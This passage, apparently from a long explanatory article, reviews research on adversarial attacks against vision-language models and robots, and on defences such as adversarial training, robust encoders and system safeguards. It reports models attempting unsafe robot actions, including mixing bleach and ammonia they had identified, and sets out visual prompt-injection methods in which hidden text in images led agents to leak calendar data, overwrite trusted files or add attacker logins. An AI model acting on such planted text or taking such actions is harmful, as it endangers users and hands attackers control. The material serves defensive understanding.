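| Pictures with harmless objects swapped in | 291 of 300 (97%) |

For the swapped pictures, Robocurve left the real objects in place and changed only the images the model received. In those images, an apple replaced the doll, a pot replaced the toaster, and the bottles had the labels of ordinary drinks.

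Neither condition used an image optimised against any of the models, so the results don't show whether a printed pattern could have the same effect. To swap the pictures, an attacker would already need complete control of the camera feed, much like the perception oracle that Zhang and colleagues imagined for assistants. The 97% is therefore closer to a limit on what a perfect perception attack could achieve than to a measurement of a real one.

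That figure also doesn't show that the models are more willing to do harm. A model that pours from a bottle with a juice label has no evidence of danger, and a person with only the same pictures would probably pour too. The blurred trials reflect worse on the models, because a blurred picture is itself a reason to stop, and a dirty lens could produce one without any attacker. Four of the models went ahead in 97% to 100% of the blurred trials. Gemini did so in 45%, which suggests that models can be cautious when visibility is poor, but it still made an unsafe attempt in 85% of the trials with swapped objects.

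These errors affected more than the component, because the models chose to act and moved the arms. But another AI model judged whether each trial counted as an attempt, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. Antipov notes that the percentages measure decisions, not the probability of injury.

Models do not always refuse even when the pictures are clear. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by Robocurve and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested similar tasks with unaltered cameras. Six models that set the position of the robot's grippers refused in only 18% of 612 trials on the real robot. When they did not refuse, the most common reason was that the model misidentified the object. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll as a doll. Some hazards, such as a can of compressed air on a burner, were also harder to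 spot than those in RoboSpoof, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results with clear pictures.

Correct perception wouldn't have prevented every unsafe action, though. When Sun and colleagues gave the models the objects' names in a simulated version, they refused 18% of the time, compared with 19% without the names. In the real trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia in 21 of 22 attempts at the pouring task and still tried to mix them in 18. An attacker who falsifies the picture can keep a model from recognizing a danger, but on these tasks the models often attempted the unsafe action even when they knew what the objects were.

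Anthropic's models show the same gap in simulation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely in written hypotheticals, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But because the models made these mistakes without being attacked, anyone who tests an attack on a robot has to subtract the mistakes the robot would have made anyway.

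### Optimised images and robot arms

Computed perturbations can severely disrupt robots if they reach the model intact. *SteerTrace* (2026) attacked world action models, which predict how a scene will change as they choose a robot's movements. It computed one perturbation for each model and used it on every task. In one simulated test suite, six models' success rates fell from 87.0–93.5% to 0–2%. Other perturbations of the same size did far less damage, so noise alone doesn't explain the result.

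*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) altered the picture that shows a simulated robot its goal. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, success in one navigation task fell from 86.0% to 30.0%. In a task with a cube, the attack moved the picture's embedding almost all the way to the false target, but success fell only from 81.4% to 62.3%. The damage depended on how much the task relied on the falsified detail.

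The same study tested attacks on the camera pictures against a check that flags any frame that differs too much from what the model predicted. The check reliably caught a single altered frame but missed a consistent series of altered frames about half the time. It may therefore also miss physical attacks such as stickers, which stay on the object from one frame to the next.

Neither study tested perturbations captured by a camera. *PASA-KV* (2026) tested attacks on robot-control models in simulation and in controlled tabletop trials with a real robot arm. A trial with a real arm tests a physical attack only if the camera captures the pattern itself, because changes in light, angle and focus can weaken it. A fair test would put a printed patch on the table, move the patch and the lamp between trials, and compare the patch with an equally conspicuous, unoptimised pattern.

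### Harm outside tests

None of these studies documents a crash or injury caused by an altered sign, patch or picture outside a test, or an attack by anyone other than researchers. This is weak evidence that neither has ever happened, because the studies were designed to measure attacks, not to investigate accidents. An investigator can find a sticker that is still on a sign, but a car that brakes sharply behind a striped trailer leaves no such evidence, and its owner would probably report an ordinary fault.

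## Whether attackers have easier ways to reach the same end

Much of the sceptics' case in 2018 rested on easier alternatives, such as knocking over a stop sign to make cars miss it. While Gilmer and colleagues had reasoned about what a sensible attacker would do, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined what attackers had actually done. The team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, and could describe systems that academics seldom see.

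### Facebook's filters and a month of phishing pages

Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, and a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past all of them. The first layer looks for automation, which stops anyone who sends a rapid series of test pictures. The second checks how the sender got permission to post, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The third looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast. Only the fourth examines the content, with the kind of image classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible, and Facebook may respond to the same post in different ways, so the spammer learns little from each failure. Many papers on evading content filters instead assume that the attacker faces a single classifier and can query it without limit.

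For these reasons, a pixel-level attack on Facebook's nudity filter looks like a poor use of a spammer's time. They are less of an obstacle to the death cap post, which a single ordinary account could test privately with Grok and then publish once.

To find out what attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. An unnamed security company let them search the logs of a commercial detector that analyzes screenshots of web pages with several image classifiers, including one for logos and one for login forms. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 sites that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers had to go through 4,600 of the screenshots to find 100 possible adversarial examples, and they stopped there. The other screenshots they reviewed had produced uncertain results for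 more ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that wasn't in the detector's training data.

On the 100 candidate pages, the phishers mostly tampered with company names and logos. They changed the style of the name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped something on 20. Sixteen pages had no company name and 13 had no logo. A few disguised the login form, for instance by writing "Passwrd". Some pages used more than one of the eleven tricks, since the counts add up to 147. None of the tricks requires computing a model's gradients, and phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

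Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain, because it is extremely hard to tell whether the maker of a picture used an algorithm or a good guess. Their selection method could also have overlooked faint changes. They searched only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, which excluded any perturbation that produced a confident wrong answer. They then picked the candidates by eye, and people easily miss a change of 8 steps out of 255. The study is good evidence that criminals have some success with simple tricks, but it does little to rule out that some use subtler methods.

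### What practitioners say

Companies have mostly treated attacks on their models as a low priority, according to surveys summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues. When Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020, most participants didn't know how to respond to such attacks, and their main worry was poisoning, or tampering with the training data. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general reply was "Why do so?" Another team interviewed developers that year and found that a third felt insecure about the attacks, although most lacked the understanding to secure their systems.

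In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. Plenty of more common attacks already got past detection, so Berlin saw little reason to give adversarial examples top priority.

A 2021 contest also suggests that skilled labour is a bigger constraint on attackers than computation. Entrants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors accepted them, without changing how the pages looked. The winning team needed 320 queries to the detectors and the third-placed entrant needed 608, so the winners' attack was more efficient by query count, a measure researchers often use. But the two winners finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others did, while the third-placed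 entrant worked alone and finished on day 12.

The surveys are better evidence of practitioners' priorities than of the risk. Many developers said in 2021 that they had never thought about securing their models, so they probably wouldn't know if someone had attacked those models. The surveys also predate the assistants that millions of people now ask about pictures, so practitioners today may well answer differently.

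### Labels that override the picture

An attacker's easiest alternative to a perturbation is to add written words to the picture. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues put handwritten labels on household objects and found that CLIP's ability to read could override everything else in the photograph. When they stuck a note saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

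OpenAI noted that attacking a model with written text needs only "pen and paper", and Goh and colleagues thought a six-year-old could do it. They overlaid text in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made a classifier built on CLIP label the picture a waste container 95% of the time. "Shark" produced the label great white shark 62% of the time, and a row of dollar signs produced piggy bank 36% of the time.

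Within days, Stanislav Fort tested in *Pixels still beat text* whether a perturbation could override a label. Adding a sticker with the correct name to each of 10,000 small photographs raised CLIP's accuracy from 87% to 100%. With access to the model's weights, Fort could still easily change the classification with a faint perturbation. The attack was much weaker when limited to the sticker's pixels, so CLIP's reading of the sticker was harder to disrupt than its perception of the rest of the picture.

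### Planting commands

Text has done far better than perturbations when the attacker wants a model to carry out an order. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. In its tests, the user asked an ordinary question about a picture, and the attacker controlled only the picture. An attack succeeded if the model revealed private information or called a software tool exactly as the attacker wanted. The tool call is hard to get right because one misspelt word can make it fail.

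| Method | Success on commercial models |
|---|---|
| Perturbations computed on other models | 0% |
| Ordinary written instructions | at most 18% |
| Written instructions refined over repeated attempts | at least 47% |

The commercial models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The refined attack was a single visible line of text at the top of the picture, which another language model reworded after each failure. On open models, the refined text succeeded at least 82% of the time, and the perturbations again failed every time. Much of the improvement came from rephrasing the first draft of the line, which raised the average success rate for tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7% before any refinement.

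Chen and colleagues suggest that models may treat text in a picture as information to report rather than an order, which would explain why ordinary instructions did so badly. They also tried the attack on OpenClaw, a real agent they had connected to a public chat channel. A stranger's picture made the agent overwrite a trusted file of notes, and the stranger could then get it to run code on the owner's server.

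The failure of the perturbations fits the earlier evidence that images optimised for exact output rarely transfer. Even the few partial successes that Liu and Lao recorded came mostly from screenshots and documents, where copying out text is already a reasonable response. But the comparison has little bearing on the death cap image, whose maker only had to change what Grok perceived. Chen and colleagues didn't test that goal.

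### Text that people overlook

Anyone who looks closely at a picture can notice a visible line of text in it. An attacker can hide the text by making it appear only after the picture has left the user's screen. Trail of Bits, a security firm, did this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), using the fact that many products shrink large pictures before the model receives them.

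The blending that shrinks a picture can give some of the original pixels far more weight than others. Suppose software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width with a common formula called bicubic interpolation. In one version, the four central pixels of each 4 by 4 block have a weight of about 0.32 each, and the other twelve have weights near or below zero. Brightening the central four by 40 steps raises the pixel in the small picture by about

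4 × 0.32 × 40 ≈ 51.

The plain average of the block, which is roughly what a person sees from a normal distance, rises by only 10. An attacker can do this across a dark area, everywhere except where the letters should be, so that dark text stands out in the small picture while the large one still looks uniformly dark.

In this case, the model correctly reads a picture that the user never saw, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate model but does need to work out how the product shrinks images. Trail of Bits got the attack to work on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In the most serious test, a user gave a picture to Gemini's command-line tool, which then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. That depended on a default setting in a connected service that approved every action without asking. The firm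 doesn't say how often the attacks failed.

Text can also be too faint to notice at full size. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes InkJect, an attack from the security company DeepKeep that hides text in a picture with methods such as white lettering on a white background. DeepKeep put the picture in a public code repository. When a developer told a model to use the repository and add a simple information page to a website, the model also added a login system that gave the attacker full access. Slanted text got past scanners that rely on text recognition, but the models could still read it. The attack worked on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models, at varying success rates that Davison doesn't give. DeepKeep has a commercial interest in alarm about such attacks, and its chief technology officer used the announcement to call for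 purpose-built security.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes a third method, which hides instructions in busy textures such as woven fabric, dense leaves and reptile scales.

### Perturbations that make text legible

Text hidden from people may also be unreadable to the model. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues (2026), at Cisco, tested this with 1,000 harmful requests in pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They call the attack prompt injection, but it is closer to a jailbreak because the requests were attempts to get forbidden help. The models began to read the text reliably at a font size of about 8 to 10 pixels. Heavy blur cut the attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.7%, and rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate on three of the four models.

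Even when legible, pictures of harmful requests worked less often than ordinary text on GPT-4o and Claude, which had stronger safety training. GPT-4o gave some harmful help in 7.7% of cases when the request was a picture with a font size of 20 pixels, and in 35.6% when it was ordinary text. For Claude, the rates were 16.4% and 46.6%. On Mistral-Large-3 and a small Qwen model, legible pictures worked almost as well as ordinary text.

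Cisco's researchers then tried to make the failed pictures work, using 50 requests that had succeeded as text on both GPT-4o and Claude but failed as tiny, blurred or rotated images. They used four public models to compute perturbations that moved each picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its text. No pixel value changed by more than 12.5% of the scale, or about 32 steps out of 255.

After the perturbation, Claude's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 28% on heavily blurred pictures, and GPT-4o's rose from 0% to 16% on text rotated by 90 degrees. In other cases, the perturbation made the text easier to read but also led to more refusals. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 pictures before the change and only 10 after it, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and just one attempt succeeded. Some of the gains may be due to chance, because the team had selected requests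 that failed the first time, and a few might have worked on a second try without the perturbation.

According to Cisco, the perturbations made the text readable to the models without making it clearer to people. If so, a filter that extracts text from pictures could miss a request that the model answers. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) also combine the two methods, adding faint text and then a perturbation that strengthens its meaning for the model. They report better results on several commercial models than earlier attacks achieved. An attacker may therefore use a perturbation to hide planted text better, instead of choosing between the two methods.

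### When a perturbation is worth the trouble

Text is enough for an attacker when nobody will examine the picture, or when everyone who does is on the attacker's side. A seller who wants a shopping agent to pick a product may not need to change the picture at all. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, rewording a product's description influenced GPT-4.1 far more than altering the product's photograph did.

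Visible text in the death cap post could make the forager suspicious. A hidden line telling Grok to approve the mushroom could work in principle, but Grok might ignore the line or mention it in the reply, and anyone who found it would have written proof of the poster's intent. A perturbation contains no instruction for Grok to ignore or mention, and no text for an auditor or a filter to find. It does leave detectable noise, but poor compression or a cheap camera can also produce noise, so it is much weaker evidence against the poster.

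The table compares the options for an attacker who can't inspect the model. The entries for cost, skill and deniability are rough judgements.

| | Visible text | Hidden text | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | Low | Computing time, often with several public models |
| Skill | Little for a label, more for a command | Moderate, and image scaling requires knowledge of the product | Highest |
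| Reliability | At most 18% for ordinary commands, at least 47% after refinement | Worked on several products, at unknown rates | 0% for commands, 22% to 54% for a chosen celebrity |
| Deniability | None | Poor once someone finds the text | Fairly good |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show that text would be better than a perturbation at making Grok misidentify a mushroom. None of these teams compared the two on such a task. A simple test would be to add hidden text to one copy of the photograph and a perturbation to another, then ask current assistants the same question about both. People should also inspect the copies, because an attack that they notice would fail against the forager.

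Deniability can outweigh the other rows. Suppose a trick earns a seller G if it works, which happens with probability p, and costs c to prepare. With probability d someone discovers it, and the seller loses L. The expected gain is

pG − c − dL.

Suppose G is $1,000. Text costs $1, works half the time and has a 50% chance of discovery, while a perturbation costs $50, works 30% of the time and has a 5% chance of discovery. Text is then the better choice only if discovery costs the seller less than about $553. A phisher who can put up a new page tomorrow loses little when someone spots a blurred logo. An established shop could lose its account, so it has far more reason to pay for a method that looks like an accident.

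### What a lack of reports can tell us

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The consultancy Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data. If that had happened, the search would surely have found more reports. But people who report AI failures may not use researchers' terms, and the search came before assistants that answer questions about pictures were widely used.

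Some people outside research use computed perturbations, but to protect their own work. Artists use tools such as Glaze, which alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it has trouble copying the artist's style. Image spam, which puts an advertisement's text into a picture, is an older practice and a real attack, but it is one of the easier methods.

How much a shortage of reports means depends on how often victims recognise an attack. Suppose that someone recognises and reports one attack in every 1,000. If 500 attacks had taken place, the chance of no report at all would be

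0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

Having no reports would then be only about 1.6 times as likely if there had been no attacks. If people reported one attack in ten, 500 attacks would almost certainly have produced some reports, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence against that many attacks. Blurred logos are closer to the second case because an analyst can spot one in a screenshot. A forager who falls ill after trusting an assistant would probably never suspect the photograph, and whoever posted it may have deleted it by then.

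The same reasoning is no evidence that hidden attacks are common. To find out how common they are, platforms would have to keep the exact picture that led to a serious mistake, blur or compress it slightly, and ask the model about it again. If the model no longer made the mistake but a person could still see the same thing in the picture, investigators would have reason to look for a perturbation.

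## Whether the weakness can be removed or contained

People can't tell when someone has made faint changes to a photograph's pixels, so protection has to come from the model or the system around it. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build vision models that such changes can't mislead, but most published defences failed under serious attack. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing have held up, but both require a lot of computation and neither comes close to solving the problem.

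### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a training picture, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, f the model with weights θ, and L the loss. The inner maximisation is the attacker's side of the contest. For each picture, projected gradient descent searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed picture. In the next round the attack starts again, against the new weights. A faint pattern that the attack can reverse at will stops being useful for telling a death cap from an oyster mushroom, so the model has to rely on something sturdier.

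The inner search takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes that ordinary models classify almost perfectly. Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic pictures and still got only 74% right when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. That was three points above the previous record.

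An extrapolation from many smaller training runs suggested that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the day. Part of the shortfall came from the test itself. In a small study, people also got about 10% of the attacked pictures wrong, because the perturbation had changed what the pictures showed. The forecast assumes that training methods stay as they were in 2024, so it is better evidence of how little adding chips would help than of what a new idea could achieve.

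Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, but papers on them seldom compare their accuracy with that of an undefended model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for 186 published models. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, 30 adversarially trained models averaged 73.1% on clean pictures and 46.7% on pictures attacked at 4/255. Ordinary models with the same designs scored 8.5 points higher on the clean pictures. The true gap may be larger, because Bunzel used scores for ordinary models trained with the original recipes, and later recipes give better results.

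Under Goodfellow's rule, a defence reduces total error only if the share of pictures that are attacks exceeds a / (a + b), where a is the accuracy lost on clean pictures and b is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. This defence loses 8.5 points and gains 46.7 (assuming that an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong), so it helps only if more than 15% of pictures are attacks, and few services face a rate close to that.

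### A guarantee with a small radius

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might find perturbations that the training attack missed. Randomised smoothing can provide a proof for small perturbations. Software makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the range of possible noisy copies still largely overlaps the old one, so the share of votes for each label can change only gradually.

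Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues worked out in 2019 exactly how gradually. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. No perturbation with a total length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Length here means the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a bell curve has a share p of its area to the left. In the worst case, the boundary between two labels is a flat wall standing directly in the attacker's path. If 90% of the copies fall on the right side of the wall, the picture is 1.28 standard deviations away from it, and the attacker has to cover that whole distance to bring the vote down to 50%.

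Take pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of σ = 0.25, which is already heavy, and p = 90%. The certified radius is

0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture by 8/255 has a length of

8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2,

or 38 times the radius. Spread evenly over the picture, a length of 0.32 allows about a fifth of one step out of 255 per value. Quadrupling the noise would raise that to less than one step, if the classifier could still recognise anything at all. The proof is sound, but it covers perturbations far smaller than the ones attackers use. It also takes a great many runs of the model for each picture, since p has to be a cautious statistical estimate.

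### Why confidence in defences fell

Defences that need less computation have appeared every year, but adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, have kept beating them. Zhang and colleagues summarise the record. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and got around the seven that only obscured the gradient. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more.

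A defence can hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels, 17 steps apart, before the classifier receives the picture. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the level it rounds to, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, so it leaves the picture unchanged and the model appears to resist the attack.

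A change of 8 steps can still get through the rounding. It pushes about 8 in every 17 values across a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps a full 17 steps, so the average change is 8 steps, the same as without the defence. The attacker only needs to know which way to change the values, and can find out by running the picture through the rounding as normal but calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Athalye and colleagues used this method against several of the 2018 defences.

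In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence inspired by the small movements of the human eye. The model classifies several shrunken, jittered and noisy versions of a picture together. It also combines predictions from its intermediate layers, because a photograph of a dog altered to be classified as a car still produces mostly dog-like features partway through the network. They reported that the model matched the robustness of the best adversarially trained models with a hundredth of the computation or less. Attacks on it also produced patterns that people could recognise, which looked like a sign of human-like vision.

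Later that year, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr retested the defence and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions had hidden the gradient. When the team adapted its attack to both, accuracy at 8/255 fell from the roughly 50% to 60% first reported to below 15%.

This history is a good reason to discount any new defence until someone other than its inventors has tried hard to break it. But it doesn't show that robust vision is impossible, since humans manage it and adversarially trained models have kept much of their measured robustness through the same years of attacks.

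### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Since so many VLMs use CLIP or something like it, a robust version of CLIP could protect many of them at once. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, built one called FARE. It needs no labels. For each picture x, training lowers

max over |z − x| ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. Every permitted alteration z of a death cap photograph should get nearly the embedding that ordinary CLIP gave the unaltered photograph. Clean pictures keep roughly their old embeddings, so a developer can swap the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the rest. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

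The team put FARE into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked with full access to the weights, at 4/255. Accuracy on a standard set of questions about photographs fell from 74.5% to 0% with ordinary CLIP, and from 68.3% to 30.5% with FARE. The team also tried to force LLaVA to output one of six exact sentences, such as advice to sell stocks. This worked in all 150 attempts with ordinary CLIP and in none with FARE.

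FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text inside pictures from 37.1% to 27.6%, measured on unaltered images. This matters for the attacks in the case studies because printed text was the most reliable obstacle Zhang and colleagues met when they altered medicine boxes and news articles, and an encoder that reads less well provides less of that protection.

Later teams have mostly scaled up the idea. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) built LLaVA around encoders of up to a billion parameters that had been adversarially trained at 4/255. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used adversarial training both when training CLIP and when teaching LLaVA to answer questions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared several options under a stronger attack and a budget of 8/255. The scores are averages over four sets of questions.

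| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean pictures | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE, retrained at a higher resolution | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training on images and captions | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, with adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | 49.4% | 30.2% |

That is real progress in two years, and the best encoder also lost less of its ability to read. But the attacker could still ruin about two in five of the answers that the last model would have got right. FARE had blocked every attack that tried to force a chosen sentence, but only at a small budget. At 8/255, the budget of the death cap photograph, Malik and colleagues found that most such attacks succeeded against FARE, though the newer models still resisted them.

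Adversarial training failed when it started from an ordinary CLIP image encoder and trained only the parts of the model that process the encoder's output. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. If the encoder has already replaced a mushroom with something else, the language model has no information from which to recover the mushroom.

In all these tests, the attacker has the model's weights, which someone attacking a commercial assistant wouldn't have. A robust encoder would probably do better against pictures computed on public models. Schlarmann and colleagues found that pictures made with ordinary CLIP barely affected LLaVA when it used FARE as its encoder, but an attacker who knew this could compute the pictures on FARE, which is also public.

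Malik and colleagues also tested a defence that takes much less compute: adding random noise to each picture before an ordinary LLaVA received it. Accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean pictures. The noise raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attacked pictures and those of the originals from 0.53 to 0.71. It still helped against an attacker who averaged over many noisy versions, but not against one who had access to the weights and could adapt fully to the defence. Given what happened to earlier defences based on randomness, adding noise is best seen as a way to hinder casual attackers.

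### Whether newer or larger models resist without special training

Developers may not need any of this if models become robust as they improve. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) seems to offer some support for this idea. The researchers attacked the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's newer Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about photographs.

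| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 32.4% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Llama lost fewer points at the largest budgets, so Fox and colleagues call it more robust in this setting and suggest that its design and larger training set may be the reason. The evidence for this is weak, partly because Llama started at 42.8% and had fewer right answers to lose. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on the full set of questions, so something was probably wrong with how the study prompted the model or prepared the pictures, as the team acknowledges.

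The attack was also weak. Schlarmann and colleagues brought a smaller LLaVA-1.5 down to 0% at 4/255, while the larger one tested here kept 80.6%. At a budget of 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still got half the answers right. Some questions are easy to guess without a picture, and the scoring accepted partial matches, but an effective attack would have pushed the model towards wrong answers. Llama's score even rose between 4/255 and 128/255, although the larger budget permits everything the smaller one does. The attack took only 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget, and evidently missed damaging pictures within that budget.

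Other evidence suggests that robustness is unlikely to come as a by-product of other improvements. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens conversations about images for harmful content. Perturbations of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that letting a model compute for longer before answering can improve its scores on clean pictures without improving them on attacked ones. Extra computation helped when training had already made the model somewhat robust, though most of the models tested were small. Some recent versions of commercial models resist known attacks better than their predecessors, while others do worse.

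### Making the system safe instead

A company can accept that its model is easy to mislead and limit the harm a misled model can do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most businesses should do this. The paper first appeared in 2023 and came out at an AI ethics conference in 2025.

Their argument rests on a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacked inputs cause the robust model no extra errors, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

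z < A × p.

If a model is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, a robust version is worth using only if it loses at most 0.95 points, which means it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This limit doesn't account for the cost of training the robust version. In Bunzel's comparison on ImageNet, robust models lose 8.5 points on average.

The answer changes when attacks cost more than ordinary errors. Put in the ImageNet averages, so that the robust model gets 46.7% of attacked pictures right and the ordinary one gets none. With attacks still at 1%, the robust model pays off once an error under attack costs at least

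(0.99 × 8.5) / (0.01 × 46.7) ≈ 18

times as much as an ordinary one. An assistant that misnames a garden flower does almost no harm, while one that approves a death cap may kill somebody, so the ratio for mushroom questions could be far above 18. Raff and colleagues accept that unequal costs can justify a robust model, and give the example of a fraudulent loan whose money leaves the country. Their perspective is that of the company, however. If a poisoned forager costs the platform nothing, the platform's own sums will come out in favour of doing nothing.

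Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and firms whose models other companies build on, and for anyone who ships a model to users' own devices, where attackers can take it apart. They say these groups should plan for robust models. For everyone else, they recommend safeguards that don't involve machine learning. In one case they discuss, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, so that fooling the camera would have gained the criminals nothing.

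They also suggest random audits, in which a company has experts check a sample of the model's answers. This limits how common successful attacks can be without anyone noticing. If 300 random answers include no attack, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of its traffic. Such an audit would expose a seller who manipulates thousands of listings, but it would almost certainly miss a single manipulated mushroom post.

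### What each safeguard stops

**A second source of evidence** helps when it doesn't depend on the same pixels. A shopping agent could treat boots as waterproof only if the written description says so. Altering the photograph would then not be enough, and a seller who also put the false claim in writing would leave proof of fraud. Searching the web with the picture is a much weaker check, because Zhang and colleagues' perturbations also misled the image searches of Google, Yandex and Bing. A second vision model is also a weak check if it learned from similar pictures and captions. In the mushroom case, there may be no other evidence to consult.

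**Having the model describe the image** exposes some errors to people who know better, as with the Tylenol box, provided the platform requires the description even when a question asks for a short answer. It doesn't help the forager, who couldn't identify the mushroom and would only find the answer more convincing if it included "this is an oyster mushroom." It also misses attacks that draw an agent's attention to a product without changing what the agent perceives. Warning ordinary VLMs that a picture might be, or certainly was, adversarial hardly improved their answers in tests by Malik and colleagues.

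Asking the user to confirm a purchase would probably stop the candy watch but not the boots. A spending limit or an easy return would at least cap the loss without relying on the user's attention. Neither helps when the harm comes from advice, or from a robot that acts before anyone can object.

**Signed camera images** carry a cryptographic signature, attached by the camera's hardware, that lets anyone check whether the pixels have changed. Researchers have designed versions that allow harmless edits such as cropping. A perturbation added after the photograph was taken would break the signature, so the death cap post would fail if Grok refused to judge unsigned pictures. But nearly all pictures online are unsigned, including every historical photograph in the "fake news" test, so refusing to judge them would make the assistant useless for most questions. The signature also proves only that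 a camera recorded the scene. Stickers on a road sign, stripes on a trailer and a card reading "oyster mushroom" would all produce validly signed pictures, and so would a photograph of a screen showing the altered image, provided the perturbation survives the camera. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of solution hypothetical for now.

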